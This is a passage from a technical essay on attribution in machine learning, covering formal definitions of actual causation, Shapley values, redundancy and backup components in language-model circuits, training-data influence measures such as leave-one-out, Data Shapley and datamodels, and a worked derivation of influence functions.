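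This first version was too permissive. Suppose a prisoner dies if Ann loads Bob's gun and Bob shoots, or if Carl shoots. Ann loads the gun, Bob does not shoot, and Carl does. The 2001 definition counts Ann's loading as a cause because it lets us imagine that Bob shot and Carl didn't. A 2005 revision requires the outcome to occur even if we make only some of the imagined changes. If we imagine only that Carl didn't shoot, the prisoner lives, so Ann's loading no longer counts as a cause.

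Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified the definition by letting us fix other variables only at their actual values. We can then fix B only at 1, so A=1 is not a cause by itself. A=1 and B=1 together are the cause, and each is part of it. Halpern admits that he knows no convincing argument that any one definition is right.

Chockler and Halpern (2004) added degrees of responsibility to the 2001 definition in *Responsibility and Blame*. A cause has responsibility 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables we must change before the outcome depends on that cause. A and B each have responsibility 1/2, because we must change one input before the other becomes decisive. If a candidate wins a vote 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If she wins 6–5, each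 of her six voters has responsibility 1. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the measure to check how well a system tolerates faults, since the failure of a component with responsibility 1 would change the result by itself.

None of these definitions matches people's judgements in every case, because people can judge two cases differently even when the same formula describes both. If two people each give a man a lethal dose of poison, both are causes of his death. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) describes this verdict as widely accepted. Suppose instead that an assassin decides not to poison someone's coffee, and a bodyguard puts an antidote in it anyway. The victim survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote, so the formula is the same as in the poisoning case, A OR B with both equal to 1. But Halpern thinks most people would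 deny that the antidote caused the survival.

In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), Halpern concludes that causality must involve more than equations, and adds a theory of what is normal. Under that theory, we can't use a scenario in which the coffee is poisoned to show that the antidote mattered if the poisoning is abnormal enough. Testers must likewise decide which replacement values are realistic.

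### Sharing credit and guaranteeing the output

The Shapley value also divides the credit between A and B. If the replacement value is 0, the input we restore first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 1/2. If we instead average over all four combinations of inputs, the output averages 3/4 before we restore either input. Restoring the first then adds only 1/4, so each gets 1/8.

Logic-based explanation identifies features that guarantee the output. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values keeps the output the same whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. In our example, {A} and {B} are both minimal sufficient sets, so A and B are both relevant.

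We can also look for minimal contrastive sets, the smallest groups of features that could change the output if we let them vary. Here the only one is {A, B}. As *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* notes, a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal contrastive set. If the inputs don't affect each other and feed directly into the output, the minimal contrastive sets are also the causes under Halpern's 2015 definition, so a feature is part of a cause exactly when it is logically relevant.

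The table compares A OR B with A AND B, where both inputs must be 1. In both cases A and B are 1.

| Account | A OR B | A AND B |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Neither is a cause | Each is a cause |
| Galles and Pearl, deterministic | Both relevant | Both relevant |
| Actual cause, 2001 and 2005 | Each is a cause | Each is a cause |
| Actual cause, 2015 | Only the pair is a cause | Each is a cause |
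| Responsibility | 1/2 each | 1 each |
| Shapley value, replacement value 0 | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Shapley value, average over inputs | 1/8 each | 3/8 each |
| Member of a minimal sufficient set | Both | Both |

Someone who wants to switch the output off needs to know whether removing one input is enough. They can learn this from responsibility or the 2015 definition, but not from Shapley values with a replacement value of 0 or from logical relevance.

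### The dispute over Shapley values

The earlier finding that Shapley values can credit irrelevant features used this logical sense of relevance. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can even outrank relevant ones in functions of arbitrarily many yes-or-no variables.

Suppose a model with four inputs outputs 1 if W is 0 and an odd number of X, Y and Z are 1, and outputs 0 otherwise. When all four inputs are 0, the output is 0. Fixing X, Y and Z at 0 guarantees this output whatever W is, and no other minimal set does, so W is irrelevant. But if we average over all inputs, W has a Shapley value of 3/16 and X, Y and Z have −7/48 each, so the irrelevant input has the largest score in absolute terms.

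A defender can point out that W's score describes something real. The average output is 1/4 when we know nothing about the inputs, and it rises to 1/2 once we learn that W is 0. W=0 therefore made an output of 1 more likely, and the other inputs then ruled it out. The scores also depend on the replacement value. If that value were 0, all four inputs would score zero, because replacing them would change nothing.

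The critics reply that a measure of importance should agree with logical relevance. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) argues that if Shapley values measured relative importance correctly, they would be closely connected to the features that logical explanations select. This assumes the point in dispute, because a defender of Shapley values can deny that importance means helping to guarantee the output. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) adds that researchers in logic have used this definition of relevance since the 1990s, and that the paper's results would still hold if explanations had to be as small as possible. It also reports misleading scores in initial tests on publicly available classifiers, but largely leaves versions of Shapley values that use fixed replacement values to future work.

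Logical relevance, like Galles and Pearl's deterministic definition, can count a feature as relevant solely because of a combination of values that never occurs. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, a sufficient set must guarantee the prediction at every point of the feature space, even points that never occur.

### When a backup takes over

In preemption, a backup would produce the effect if the first cause failed. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise. The but-for test finds no cause here either, although it seems clear that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't.

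We can turn our example into preemption by writing the output as A OR (B AND NOT A), so that B acts only when A is 0. This gives the same output as A OR B for every combination of inputs, so a tester can't distinguish overdetermination from preemption by changing only A and B, and has to look at what happens between the inputs and the output.

H is the backup's contribution, defined as B AND NOT A. When A and B are both 1, H is 0. If we flip A, H becomes 1 and the output stays at 1. But if we flip A and hold H at its original value of 0, the output becomes 0. Flipping B leaves the output at 1, whichever other variables we hold at their original values. So under Halpern's 2015 definition, A=1 is a cause and B=1 is not part of one.

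A researcher can run the same comparison inside a network. She ablates a component once while letting later components recompute, and once while holding them at their original activations. In an invented example, the component adds 3 to the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers. Ablating it lowers the difference by 3 when later components are held fixed. When they recompute, one of them acts as a backup and contributes 2 more than before, so the difference falls by only 1.

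Holding the backup fixed can create a state that would not arise naturally. In the rock-throwing example, Suzy doesn't throw and Billy does, yet his accurate throw misses. Chockler and Halpern show that Suzy's responsibility is 1 if we allow this state and 1/2 if we don't.

Mueller gives two examples of preemption in language models. The first is backup heads, attention heads that take over when others are ablated. Researchers found them when they studied GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The second is the Hydra effect, a similar kind of self-repair after an ablation.

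Mueller adds that a simple ablation would reveal the first component but miss its backup. This is true only if the backup compensates partly, or if the researcher holds it fixed. If the backup compensated fully, ablating the first component would leave the output unchanged, and the researcher would miss both.

Deciding which component mattered is harder when their contributions are unequal. In Dyrkolbotn's example, Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a full one. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, only Julie's dose is a cause if she could have given nothing. But if her only alternative was to give half a dose, Jane's dose becomes part of the cause, even though the events are the same. Dyrkolbotn sees no good reason for the result to depend on Julie's alternatives. He argues that we should treat a possible cause as preempted only if we have independent evidence that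 it was.

Tests on networks have the same problem. Suppose two components contribute 0.5 and 1, and the model gives an answer if the total reaches 1. If we replace the larger contribution with 0, the answer disappears whether or not we keep the smaller one, so the smaller one seems unnecessary. If we replace the larger contribution with 0.5, the answer remains only if we keep the smaller one. So whether one component seems to matter depends on what we replace the other with.

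### Redundancy inside language models

Mueller argues that redundancy makes researchers systematically miss causes. Trained networks contain a lot of redundancy, since engineers can remove many of a network's weights, or train a smaller model to imitate it, without losing much performance.

He imagines two neurons that both activate a third, whose activation has an upper limit. For example, suppose each adds 4 to the third neuron's input, and the third neuron's activation is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is its input. With both neurons on, the activation is 0.9997. Removing one lowers it only to 0.982, while removing both lowers it to 0.5. A researcher who ablates one neuron at a time would probably ignore both.

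The two neurons may have different functions. One might detect geographical terms and the other political terms, and both might help the model predict a country's name. On a narrow set of questions, the two would look interchangeable. A more varied set would include questions that activate only one of them, and ablating that neuron would then have a clear effect.

Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had yet found simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components promote the same answer, their effects usually add up, so removing any one of them has a measurable effect. His case is therefore stronger for backups than for simultaneous causes. But researchers often keep only the components whose effect exceeds a cut-off, and a component can fall below it if many others contribute to the same answer, even when the group is essential.

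Mueller objects to accepting a few missed components in exchange for a practical search, because some kinds of information may be stored more redundantly than others. A search that misses redundant components would then give a distorted as well as incomplete picture of what the network does.

### Steps that matter only to the next step

A test can also miss a component that shapes an intermediate step without affecting the output, because relevance is not transitive. Mueller uses the philosopher Ned Hall's example of a hiker who survives by ducking as a boulder rolls towards her. Her survival depends on ducking, and her ducking depends on the boulder, but she would also have survived without the boulder. An account that left out the boulder could not explain why she ducked.

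Mueller expects relevance to be generally non-transitive in neural networks, except, he suggests, when everything passes through a bottleneck, such as the whole residual stream at the end of a layer. A bottleneck alone doesn't guarantee transitivity, though. In the earlier model with w = x + 2u2, x can reach y only through w, yet has no effect on y. The condition that Mueller takes from Halpern also requires the first variable to be able to produce every value of the bottleneck, and a single neuron can't do that for a whole residual stream. Researchers would have to measure how often transitivity fails in practice.

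Mueller's own case study examines how Pythia 70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, continues a numbered list that has reached 3 with "4". An earlier study had traced this behaviour to a circuit of sparse autoencoder features, in which one mechanism copies earlier parts of a list and another predicts the next item in a sequence. Because that study ignored local effects, the sequence mechanism started at an attention feature in layer 3 that had no inputs in the circuit. The circuit therefore didn't show how the model computed that feature.

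Mueller repeated the search with a different output measure. He looked for features that affect the activation of the layer 3 feature, whether or not they affect the model's prediction. This revealed the missing steps:

- Features in layer 0 respond to particular numbers.
- Features in layer 1 respond to sequences of numbers in any order.
- Features in layer 2 respond to increasing sequences.

A parallel chain starts with features that respond to all commas and narrows to features that respond to commas in lists of numbers. The layer 3 feature turned out to respond mainly to numbers rather than to sequences in general.

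The study shows that a search based on the final output can leave out informative steps, but it covers one feature in a small model. Mueller labelled the features by hand. Because there were nearly 600,000 of them, he estimated their effects from derivatives instead of ablating each one. This method still treats features one at a time, so it could miss redundant ones. He also found features that respond to numbers inside citations, but he suspects these reflect the many citations in his sample more than how the model counts.

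Mueller recommends treating each arrow in a circuit as a claim about only two neighbouring components, and keeping at least some components that matter only locally. Keeping all of them would make the circuit too large to understand. He therefore suggests using varied data, so that components with a narrow role fall below the cut-off, and checking the circuit on separate data that differ in controlled ways.

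### Searching over groups

To be sure of finding every redundant cause, a tester would have to try every combination of entities, and n entities have 2ⁿ subsets. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. Ablating them one at a time takes 144 runs per input, ablating every pair takes 10,296, and ablating every group of three takes 487,344. The heads have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets in all. With 600,000 features, there are about 180 billion pairs alone.

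Halpern proves that deciding whether a single event is a cause under his 2015 definition is NP-complete. As with the perceptron problem earlier, no known search method is quick in every case.

Of Mueller's remedies, the one that takes the least compute is to switch components on as well as off, which adds a sufficiency test to the ablation. In A OR B, this takes two extra runs and reveals both components. But both tests miss all four components if the output is (A AND B) OR (C AND D). Removing one when all four are on changes nothing because the other pair is intact, and switching one on when all four are off changes nothing because its partner is still off.

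Ablating several entities together can help. The tester first ablates all of them, so that the output disappears. She then restores them one at a time, ablating an entity again if restoring it brings the output back. In A OR B, she ends with both entities ablated and so finds the pair. This takes only n + 1 runs, provided that restoring more entities never removes the output. However, it finds only one group. In (A AND B) OR (C AND D), if she restores the entities in alphabetical order, she ends with B and D ablated and learns nothing about A and C.

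Searches that remove connections one by one have a similar limitation. In *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) propose using whole paths through a network to get around Mueller's problems. The computation needed to ablate paths grows exponentially with their length, so they first prune GPT-2 small. They permanently remove a connection if the model's most likely next word stays the same without it. They then look for paths that survive pruning on texts that need a certain skill, but not on altered texts that don't need it.

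Applied to A OR B, this pruning would remove whichever input it reached first and keep the other. Testing more texts doesn't help if the search always follows the same order. Valois and colleagues define an explanation of an image as the smallest set of pixels that preserves the output, which leads to a similar choice. If either of a cat's ears is enough for the classifier, the smallest set contains only one of them. They note that finding this set exactly would require testing every subset of pixels, so they approximate it with heat maps.

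A tester who wants to find all the relevant entities can save work by searching for contrastive sets instead of sufficient ones. Suppose a network has 20 pairs of components and gives an answer if at least one member of every pair is on. With all 40 on, there are more than a million minimal sufficient sets, because either member of each pair will do. But there are only 20 minimal contrastive sets, one for each pair, and both lists identify the same relevant components. The tester can find all 20 contrastive sets in 780 runs by ablating every pair of components. If the components were in redundant groups of three, she would have to test 9,880 groups of three. She also doesn't know the size of the groups in advance.

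Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025), in *Searching for Actual Causes*, limit the search by following only the most promising combinations. Their method starts with changes to single variables and extends those that come closest to cancelling the outcome. Once it has found a cause, it can ignore larger sets that contain it, since a cause must be minimal. The user can widen the search to find more causes, but this takes more computation. In tests on artificial causal models, the method found a good approximation to the full set of causes, including in models with randomness or with more than two values per variable.

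The method needs a measure of how close a change comes to cancelling the outcome, and Reyd and colleagues acknowledge that someone must design this measure for each problem. The output of A OR B can't serve as the measure, because it stays at 1 until both inputs are 0. But if the model adds A and B and checks whether the total is at least 1, flipping one input from 1 to 0 lowers the total from 2 to 1. A tester who can read the total can see that this flip goes halfway to cancelling the outcome.

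## When does a training example count as mattering?

To find out whether a training example mattered, a tester has to train again without it, and the result also depends on random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. We therefore define the leave-one-out effect of example i as a difference between two averages:

effect of i = E[m(A(D))] − E[m(A(D∖i))].

D is the training set, D∖i is that set without example i, and A(D) is the model trained on D. The output measure m might be the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. E is the average over the random choices.

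### Random variation between training runs

Suppose the probability a model gives the right answer has a standard deviation of 0.05 across training runs, and removing one example lowers the average probability by 0.005. If we train one model with the example and one without it, the difference between their probabilities has a standard deviation of about 0.07, which is 14 times the effect. We would need about 800 models of each kind before the effect was twice its standard error.

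This noise also makes it hard to check other methods against retraining. Researchers had reported that fast influence estimates failed to predict the results of leave-one-out retraining. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) reply that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". If the retraining results are mostly noise, even a perfect estimate of the average effect will correlate poorly with them.

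The average describes what a training procedure tends to produce, not one finished model. An applicant rejected by a particular model may want to know whether *that* model would have accepted her if it had been trained without a certain example. *MAGIC* (2025) proposes to answer such questions by holding all the random choices in training fixed, so that only a change in the data can change the output. This gives a definite answer, but the answer may differ for another seed (the number that determines a program's random choices). Averaging over many seeds gives the usual leave-one-out effect.

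We can treat the seed as part of the background state, as with a language model's random draws. An example is then irrelevant in Galles and Pearl's deterministic sense only if removing it never changes the output, whatever the seed and whichever other examples we keep. It is irrelevant in their probabilistic sense if removing it leaves the whole distribution of outputs unchanged. A leave-one-out effect of zero doesn't establish either kind of irrelevance. Suppose every model trained with an example predicts a 70% chance that an applicant will repay a loan. Without the example, half the models predict 50% and half predict 90%. The average is 70% in both cases, so the leave-one-out effect is zero, but removing the example makes the applicant's result depend on the seed.

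Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore define influence as a difference between two distributions of outputs, one with the example and one without. The tester can compare their averages, which gives the leave-one-out effect, or their variances. She can also use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the values in one distribution would have to move to match the other. When they fitted a curve to a small artificial dataset, removing the example with the largest Wasserstein distance made the predictions much more variable but moved the average only modestly. A different example had the largest effect on the average. *f-INE* (2025) also compares two distributions, because existing influence scores were inconsistent when the training data were shuffled.

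All these definitions assume that we can remove one example and leave the others unchanged. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) considers learners that affect the data they receive later. For instance, a recommendation system might learn from clicks on the items it shows. Removing an early click could change which items it shows next, and therefore which clicks follow. Under the paper's definition, the example's effect includes these changes.

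### Two copies of the same example

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training examples and gives a new input the label of the closest one. Its training involves no randomness, so we can ignore noise. Suppose each photo is described by a single numerical feature. The training set contains two identical photos with the value 2, both labelled "cat", and one with the value 5, labelled "dog". The new photo has the value 3.

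| Removed | Closest remaining example | Label of the new photo |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Cat, at distance 1 | Cat |
| One cat photo | The other cat photo, at distance 1 | Cat |
| The dog photo | Cat, at distance 1 | Cat |
| Both cat photos | Dog, at distance 2 | Dog |

The leave-one-out effect is zero for each of the three training photos, but removing both cat photos flips the label. The dog photo has no influence unless both cat photos are gone. This is the same overdetermination as in A OR B, and it is common in training data because popular texts and images appear many times.

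It also means we can't find a group's effect by adding up its members' effects. Here the sum is too small. If a prediction depended on having two examples together, removing either one would have the same effect as removing both, so the sum would be too large.

### Training on random subsets

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, calculated that measuring the leave-one-out effects of 50,000 examples to within 0.1 would take millions of training runs. They instead trained each model on a random 70% of the data. Any given example is then present for about 70% of the models and absent for the rest, so the same models can be used to test every example:

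influence of i on j = (share of models trained with i that classify j correctly) − (share of models trained without i that do).

If j is the training example i itself, this is its memorisation score. A score near 1 means that models classify the example correctly only if they trained on it. With 4,000 models, about 2,800 are trained on a given example and 1,200 are not, which keeps the standard error below 0.02.

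The method measures an example's effect when 30% of the data is missing, so it can detect copies that leave-one-out misses. Suppose each photo in our example has a 70% chance of being present. The new photo is always labeled "cat" when the first cat photo is present, and 70% of the time when it is absent, because of the second cat photo. The difference gives each cat photo an influence of 0.3.

Feldman and Zhang tested a theory of why networks memorise. According to the theory, datasets contain many rare kinds of image, and a network can recognise a rare kind only if it has memorised the label of a similar training image. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 each on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits). About 32% of ImageNet's training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage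 points, compared with 2.6 when the same number of randomly chosen training images were removed.

They then looked for pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. ImageNet had 1,641 such pairs, involving 1,462 test images. For 1,298 of those test images, only one training image had an effect that large. On CIFAR-100, removing all the training images in such pairs lowered accuracy on the paired test images from 72% to 45%. That drop accounted for nearly all of the fall in overall accuracy, from 76.1% to 73.5%.

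These results support the theory, though some of the influence reflects how people collected the images. Influence scores above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken together. But more than 80% of the scores were below 0.4, and the images in those pairs usually looked alike without coming from the same set.

The scores also depend on how much of the network the tester retrains. To save time, Feldman and Zhang took a network trained on the full dataset and retrained only its last layer. Only 38 CIFAR-100 images then had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained everything. The earlier layers had already learned from the images that the test was supposed to leave out.

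### Memorised text

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues applied the same idea to text in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021). They measured how often models correctly predicted the next token of a document, and defined counterfactual memorisation as the difference in this accuracy between models that had trained on the document and models that had not. For each of three collections (web pages, news and Wikipedia articles), they trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of some 2 million documents. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) still uses their definition.

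The highest scores went to unusual text, such as documents in capital letters, tables and mixtures of languages. A document can score low either because models can predict it without having seen that particular document, as with a templated report on share options, or because they fail to learn it even after seeing it many times, as with some badly formatted documents.

Copies also lower the score. Among about 38,000 news documents with near-duplicates, the correlation between a document's score and its number of near-duplicates was −0.39. To see why, suppose a model can learn a text from a single copy, and each copy is in the training subset with probability p. With k copies, each one's score is (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ times what it would be without the others. With ten copies and p = 0.25, each one's score is about 8% of what it would be without the others.

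Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues consider this an advantage, because they wanted to separate rare details from common knowledge. But it could mislead someone checking for privacy risks. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) measured how all the training samples of a small language model influenced each other. Samples with near-duplicates had much less influence on themselves, yet they could still be extracted from the model almost word for word. The paper recommends looking at every sample's influence on a given text, not only the text's influence on itself. In an image dataset, this was enough to reveal near-duplicates.

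### Dividing credit between examples

In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) look for a fair way to pay people for their data. They treat training examples as the players in Shapley's game and the trained model's performance as the payoff. A training example's Data Shapley value is its share of that payoff. In the nearest-neighbour example, let the payoff be 1 if the new photo gets the label "cat" and 0 otherwise, including when there is no training data. Each cat photo then gets 1/2 and the dog photo gets 0.

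Ghorbani and Zou require a fair valuation to satisfy Shapley's null-player, symmetry and additivity axioms. Leave-one-out satisfies all three, although they claim that it doesn't and that only the Shapley formula, up to a constant factor, does. Leave-one-out does fail Shapley's efficiency axiom, which is not on their list. In our example, the leave-one-out effects add up to 0, although the training set as a whole is worth 1.

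The estimation procedure adds the examples to the training set one at a time in a random order, retraining after each addition and recording the change in performance. It stops when performance is close to that of the full dataset and treats the remaining changes as zero. Each example's estimated value is its average change over many random orders.

In one experiment, they looked for mislabelled examples by inspecting the training data in order of value, starting with the lowest. This found the errors sooner than leave-one-out did for all three models tested. Leave-one-out worked reasonably well for logistic regression but was little better than random inspection for the other two. They also calculated the value of patient data from 22 British health centres for predicting colon cancer. Data from Nottingham had a clearly negative value. Age was the strongest predictor in the population as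 a whole, but diagnosed and healthy patients in Nottingham did not differ significantly in age, which may explain why these data made the model worse.

*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) says that people increasingly regard Data Shapley as a standard tool for judging data quality, particularly in healthcare. But if it determines payment, contributors can earn more by submitting duplicates. If two people supply the same cat photo, each gets half of the credit. If one of them submits it twice, each of the three copies gets 1/3, so she gets 2/3.

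### Predicting the effect of removing a group

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, tried to predict the result of training on any subset of the data. Their method works like ContextCite, with training examples in place of sentences. For each test image, they fit a linear function:

predicted output = θ₀ + the sum of θᵢ over all examples i in the training subset.

They trained 300,000 networks, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a dataset similar to CIFAR-100 but with ten classes. They measured each output as the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes, so a negative value means a wrong answer.

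On new random halves of the training set, the predictions correlated at above 0.99 with the average output of 100 retrained networks. In a harder test, Ilyas and colleagues removed groups of 10 to 1,280 images chosen for their apparent influence, and the predicted and actual effects still correlated at 0.96.

They also used the predictions to search for small groups of training images whose removal would make networks misclassify a given test image. They estimated that removing 250 or fewer training images would be enough for about half of the 300 test images, and that removing fewer than 40 would be enough for a fifth. When they retrained networks without the chosen images, they confirmed the misclassification for over 90% of the test images. These groups are contrastive sets, though not necessarily the smallest ones. Giving training images wrong labels was more effective than removing them,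 and 35 wrong labels were enough for half of the test images. A wrong label removes evidence for the correct class and also adds evidence for another.

A linear function can't represent the way copies replace each other. The table compares the methods on the nearest-neighbour example. For the datamodel, each photo is present with probability 0.5.

| Measure | Each cat photo | Dog photo | Sum for both cat photos |
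|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Influence, random 70% | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Data Shapley | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Datamodel coefficient | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Removing one cat photo has an effect of 0, and removing both has an effect of 1. Leave-one-out correctly predicts the first effect, while Data Shapley and the datamodel correctly predict the second. No fixed score for each photo could predict both. Ilyas and colleagues similarly found that, in practice, datamodels fitted on subsets of different sizes were better at predicting different kinds of removal.

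Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues considered datamodels infeasible for language models because of the many training runs required. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) argues that training data influences models consistently across scale. If so, a tester could measure that influence on small models and apply the results to large ones.

### Tracing an error to wrong labels

The same problem with groups came up in earlier work that changed labels instead of removing examples. In *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks*, Chakarov, Nori and colleagues (2016) imagine a programmer, Alice, whose classifier should distinguish vehicles from animals. A faulty script has labelled all five cars in her training data as animals, so the classifier mistakes a new car for an animal. Correcting one label does not change the prediction, because the other four are still wrong, and there are far too many sets of labels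 to try them all.

They used the probability of sufficiency, which Pearl had defined in 1999. For a training label Yᵢ with recorded value yᵢ, it is

P(the error occurs after we set Yᵢ = yᵢ, given that Yᵢ ≠ yᵢ and the error is absent).

To estimate it, a tester takes these steps:

1. Draw an alternative set of labels, most of which match the recorded ones.
2. Train on these labels. Keep the draw only if label i differs from its recorded value and the error has disappeared.
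3. Restore the recorded value of label i, train again and check whether the error returns.

The score is the share of kept draws in which the error returns. This tests sufficiency, because it restores a suspected cause where the effect is absent.

Suppose the classifier mistakes the new car for an animal whenever at least three of the five training cars are labeled "animal". We correct one car's label and let each of the other four keep its recorded value with a probability of 0.9. We then consider only the draws in which the error disappears, which are those where at most two of the other four cars are labeled "animal". Restoring the wrong label brings the error back only if exactly two are, which is true in 93% of these draws. Each wrong label therefore gets a high score, even though correcting it alone would not fix the classifier.

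Retraining for every draw would take too long, so Chakarov and colleagues built Psi, a tool that approximates the effect of changed labels from a single training run. They corrupted 10% of the labels in four datasets and used Psi to look for the labels that had caused the new errors. They then flipped the labels it flagged, without inspecting them, and trained again. The error rates below are for logistic regression on separate data.

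| Data | Corruption | Flagged labels that were wrong (logistic regression, decision trees) | Error rate: original, corrupted, after flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Reviews with a certain word marked negative | 58%, 100% | 14%, 24%, 19% |
| Incomes | One demographic group marked high-income | 70%, 100% | 19%, 25%, 23% |
| Two separate clusters | Random | 93%, 38% | 1%, 3%, 2% |
| Concentric clusters | Random | 11%, 18% | 47%, 49%, 48% |

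Picking labels at random would give 10% in the third column. Psi did much better when the errors were systematic, but little better on the concentric clusters, where the wrong labels hardly changed the classifier's performance. The method looks for labels that caused an error in the output, so it can't find wrong labels that didn't cause one. Psi handled only logistic regression and boosted decision trees, on datasets of up to 4,000 examples.

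### Changing the output and containing the fact

When a language model outputs that Paris is in France, a training document can have changed that output without stating the fact. Documents that do state it are easy to find, but finding one doesn't show that it changed the output.

| | Removing it changes the output | Removing it changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| States the fact | The only report of a local event | One of thousands of pages that place Paris in France |
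| Does not state it | A quiz that taught the model to answer in one word | A recipe for soup |

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues measured how much each training document improved a model's predictions of documents outside the training set. The two texts were identical in the pair with the highest influence they show, 0.38. A pair with an influence of 0.07 contained slightly different reports of the same ice hockey game. The researchers saw no noticeable relationship between texts in pairs below 0.02. Templated texts matched each other closely but had little influence individually, because the influence was shared among many similar documents.

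Strong influence in these models usually came with overlapping text. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues suspect that larger models would also show strong influence between documents that express the same content in different words. They suggest testing this with old and new versions of Wikipedia articles.

They also measured influence on news articles written by Grover, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but used their own smaller models, which had trained on only part of Grover's data. Their results therefore show which documents helped those models predict Grover's articles, not which documents led Grover to write them.

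A tester can check whether a model learned a fact from particular documents by searching the training data for every document that states the fact, removing them all and retraining. If the model still states the fact, she may have missed a paraphrase, or the model may have inferred the fact from other documents. If it no longer does, she can put one document back and retrain. This tests whether that document is enough for the model to learn the fact, even if thousands of others in the original data also stated it.

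## Can the effect of removing training data be estimated without retraining?

Retraining a model for every example or document we want to test usually takes too much compute. An influence function instead uses derivatives to estimate how one trained model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) would change if a single example had slightly less weight in training. Statisticians developed the method in the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) introduced it to modern machine learning.

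### Reweighting one example

Let θ stand for all the parameters and L(zᵢ, θ) for the loss on training example zᵢ, which is low when the model predicts that example well. Training on n examples looks for the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss. We now give one example, z, an extra weight ε, so the quantity to minimise becomes

(1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ).

If ε = −1/n, the extra term cancels z's share of the average, which is the same as removing z. The derivation finds how fast the minimum moves when ε is very small, then assumes it keeps moving at that rate until ε reaches −1/n.

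We need two kinds of derivative. The gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and it describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. The argument has four steps:

1. At θ̂, the gradient of the average loss is zero, because otherwise a small step could lower the loss.
2. The extra weight adds ε∇L(z, θ̂) to the gradient, so θ̂ is no longer the minimum.
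3. If we move the parameters by Δ, the gradient changes by approximately HΔ.
4. At the new minimum these two changes cancel, so HΔ = −ε∇L(z, θ̂).

To solve for Δ, we multiply both sides by the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, which converts a change in the gradient into the movement of the parameters that would produce it. With ε = −1/n, this gives

change in parameters ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

We can then estimate the change in the loss on a test example by combining this with the test example's own gradient:

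change in test loss ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

The ᵀ means we multiply matching entries and add up the products. If the result is positive, removing z would raise the test loss, so z was helping.

The inverse Hessian accounts for the other training examples, which constrain the parameters more in some directions than in others. When Koh and Liang left it out of the formula for a simple classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s, every training image of a 7 seemed to help with a test image of a 7. Many of them actually made the prediction worse.

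### The mean of 2, 4 and 9

Suppose a model has a single parameter θ and always predicts θ. The training data are 2, 4 and 9, and the loss on an example x is ½(x − θ)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, so θ̂ = 5. Removing 9 leaves 2 and 4, whose mean is 3, so the actual change in θ̂ is −2.

The gradient of the loss on 9 is θ̂ − 9 = −4. Each example's loss has a second derivative of 1, so the Hessian and its inverse are both 1. The estimated change is therefore (1/3) × 1 × (−4) = −4/3.

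This estimate has the right sign but is too small in magnitude, because it uses the Hessian for all three examples. Without the 9, only two of the three terms remain, so the Hessian falls to 2/3 and the same gradient moves the parameter further. Dividing −4/3 by 2/3 gives the exact change, −2.

Removing x changes the mean by (θ̂ − x)/(n − 1), while the estimated change is (θ̂ − x)/n. The difference shrinks quickly as n grows. The table shows the effect of removing an example that is 4 above the mean.

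| Number of examples | Actual change | Estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2 | −1.3333 | 0.6667 |
| 10 | −0.4444 | −0.4 | 0.0444 |
| 100 | −0.0404 | −0.04 | 0.0004 |

The gap is larger when we remove several examples. Removing both 4 and 9 changes the mean by −3, but the two estimates add up to only −1. If we remove k of n examples, the estimates add up to (n − k)/n of the actual change, which is 99% if we remove one example in a hundred and 50% if we remove half.

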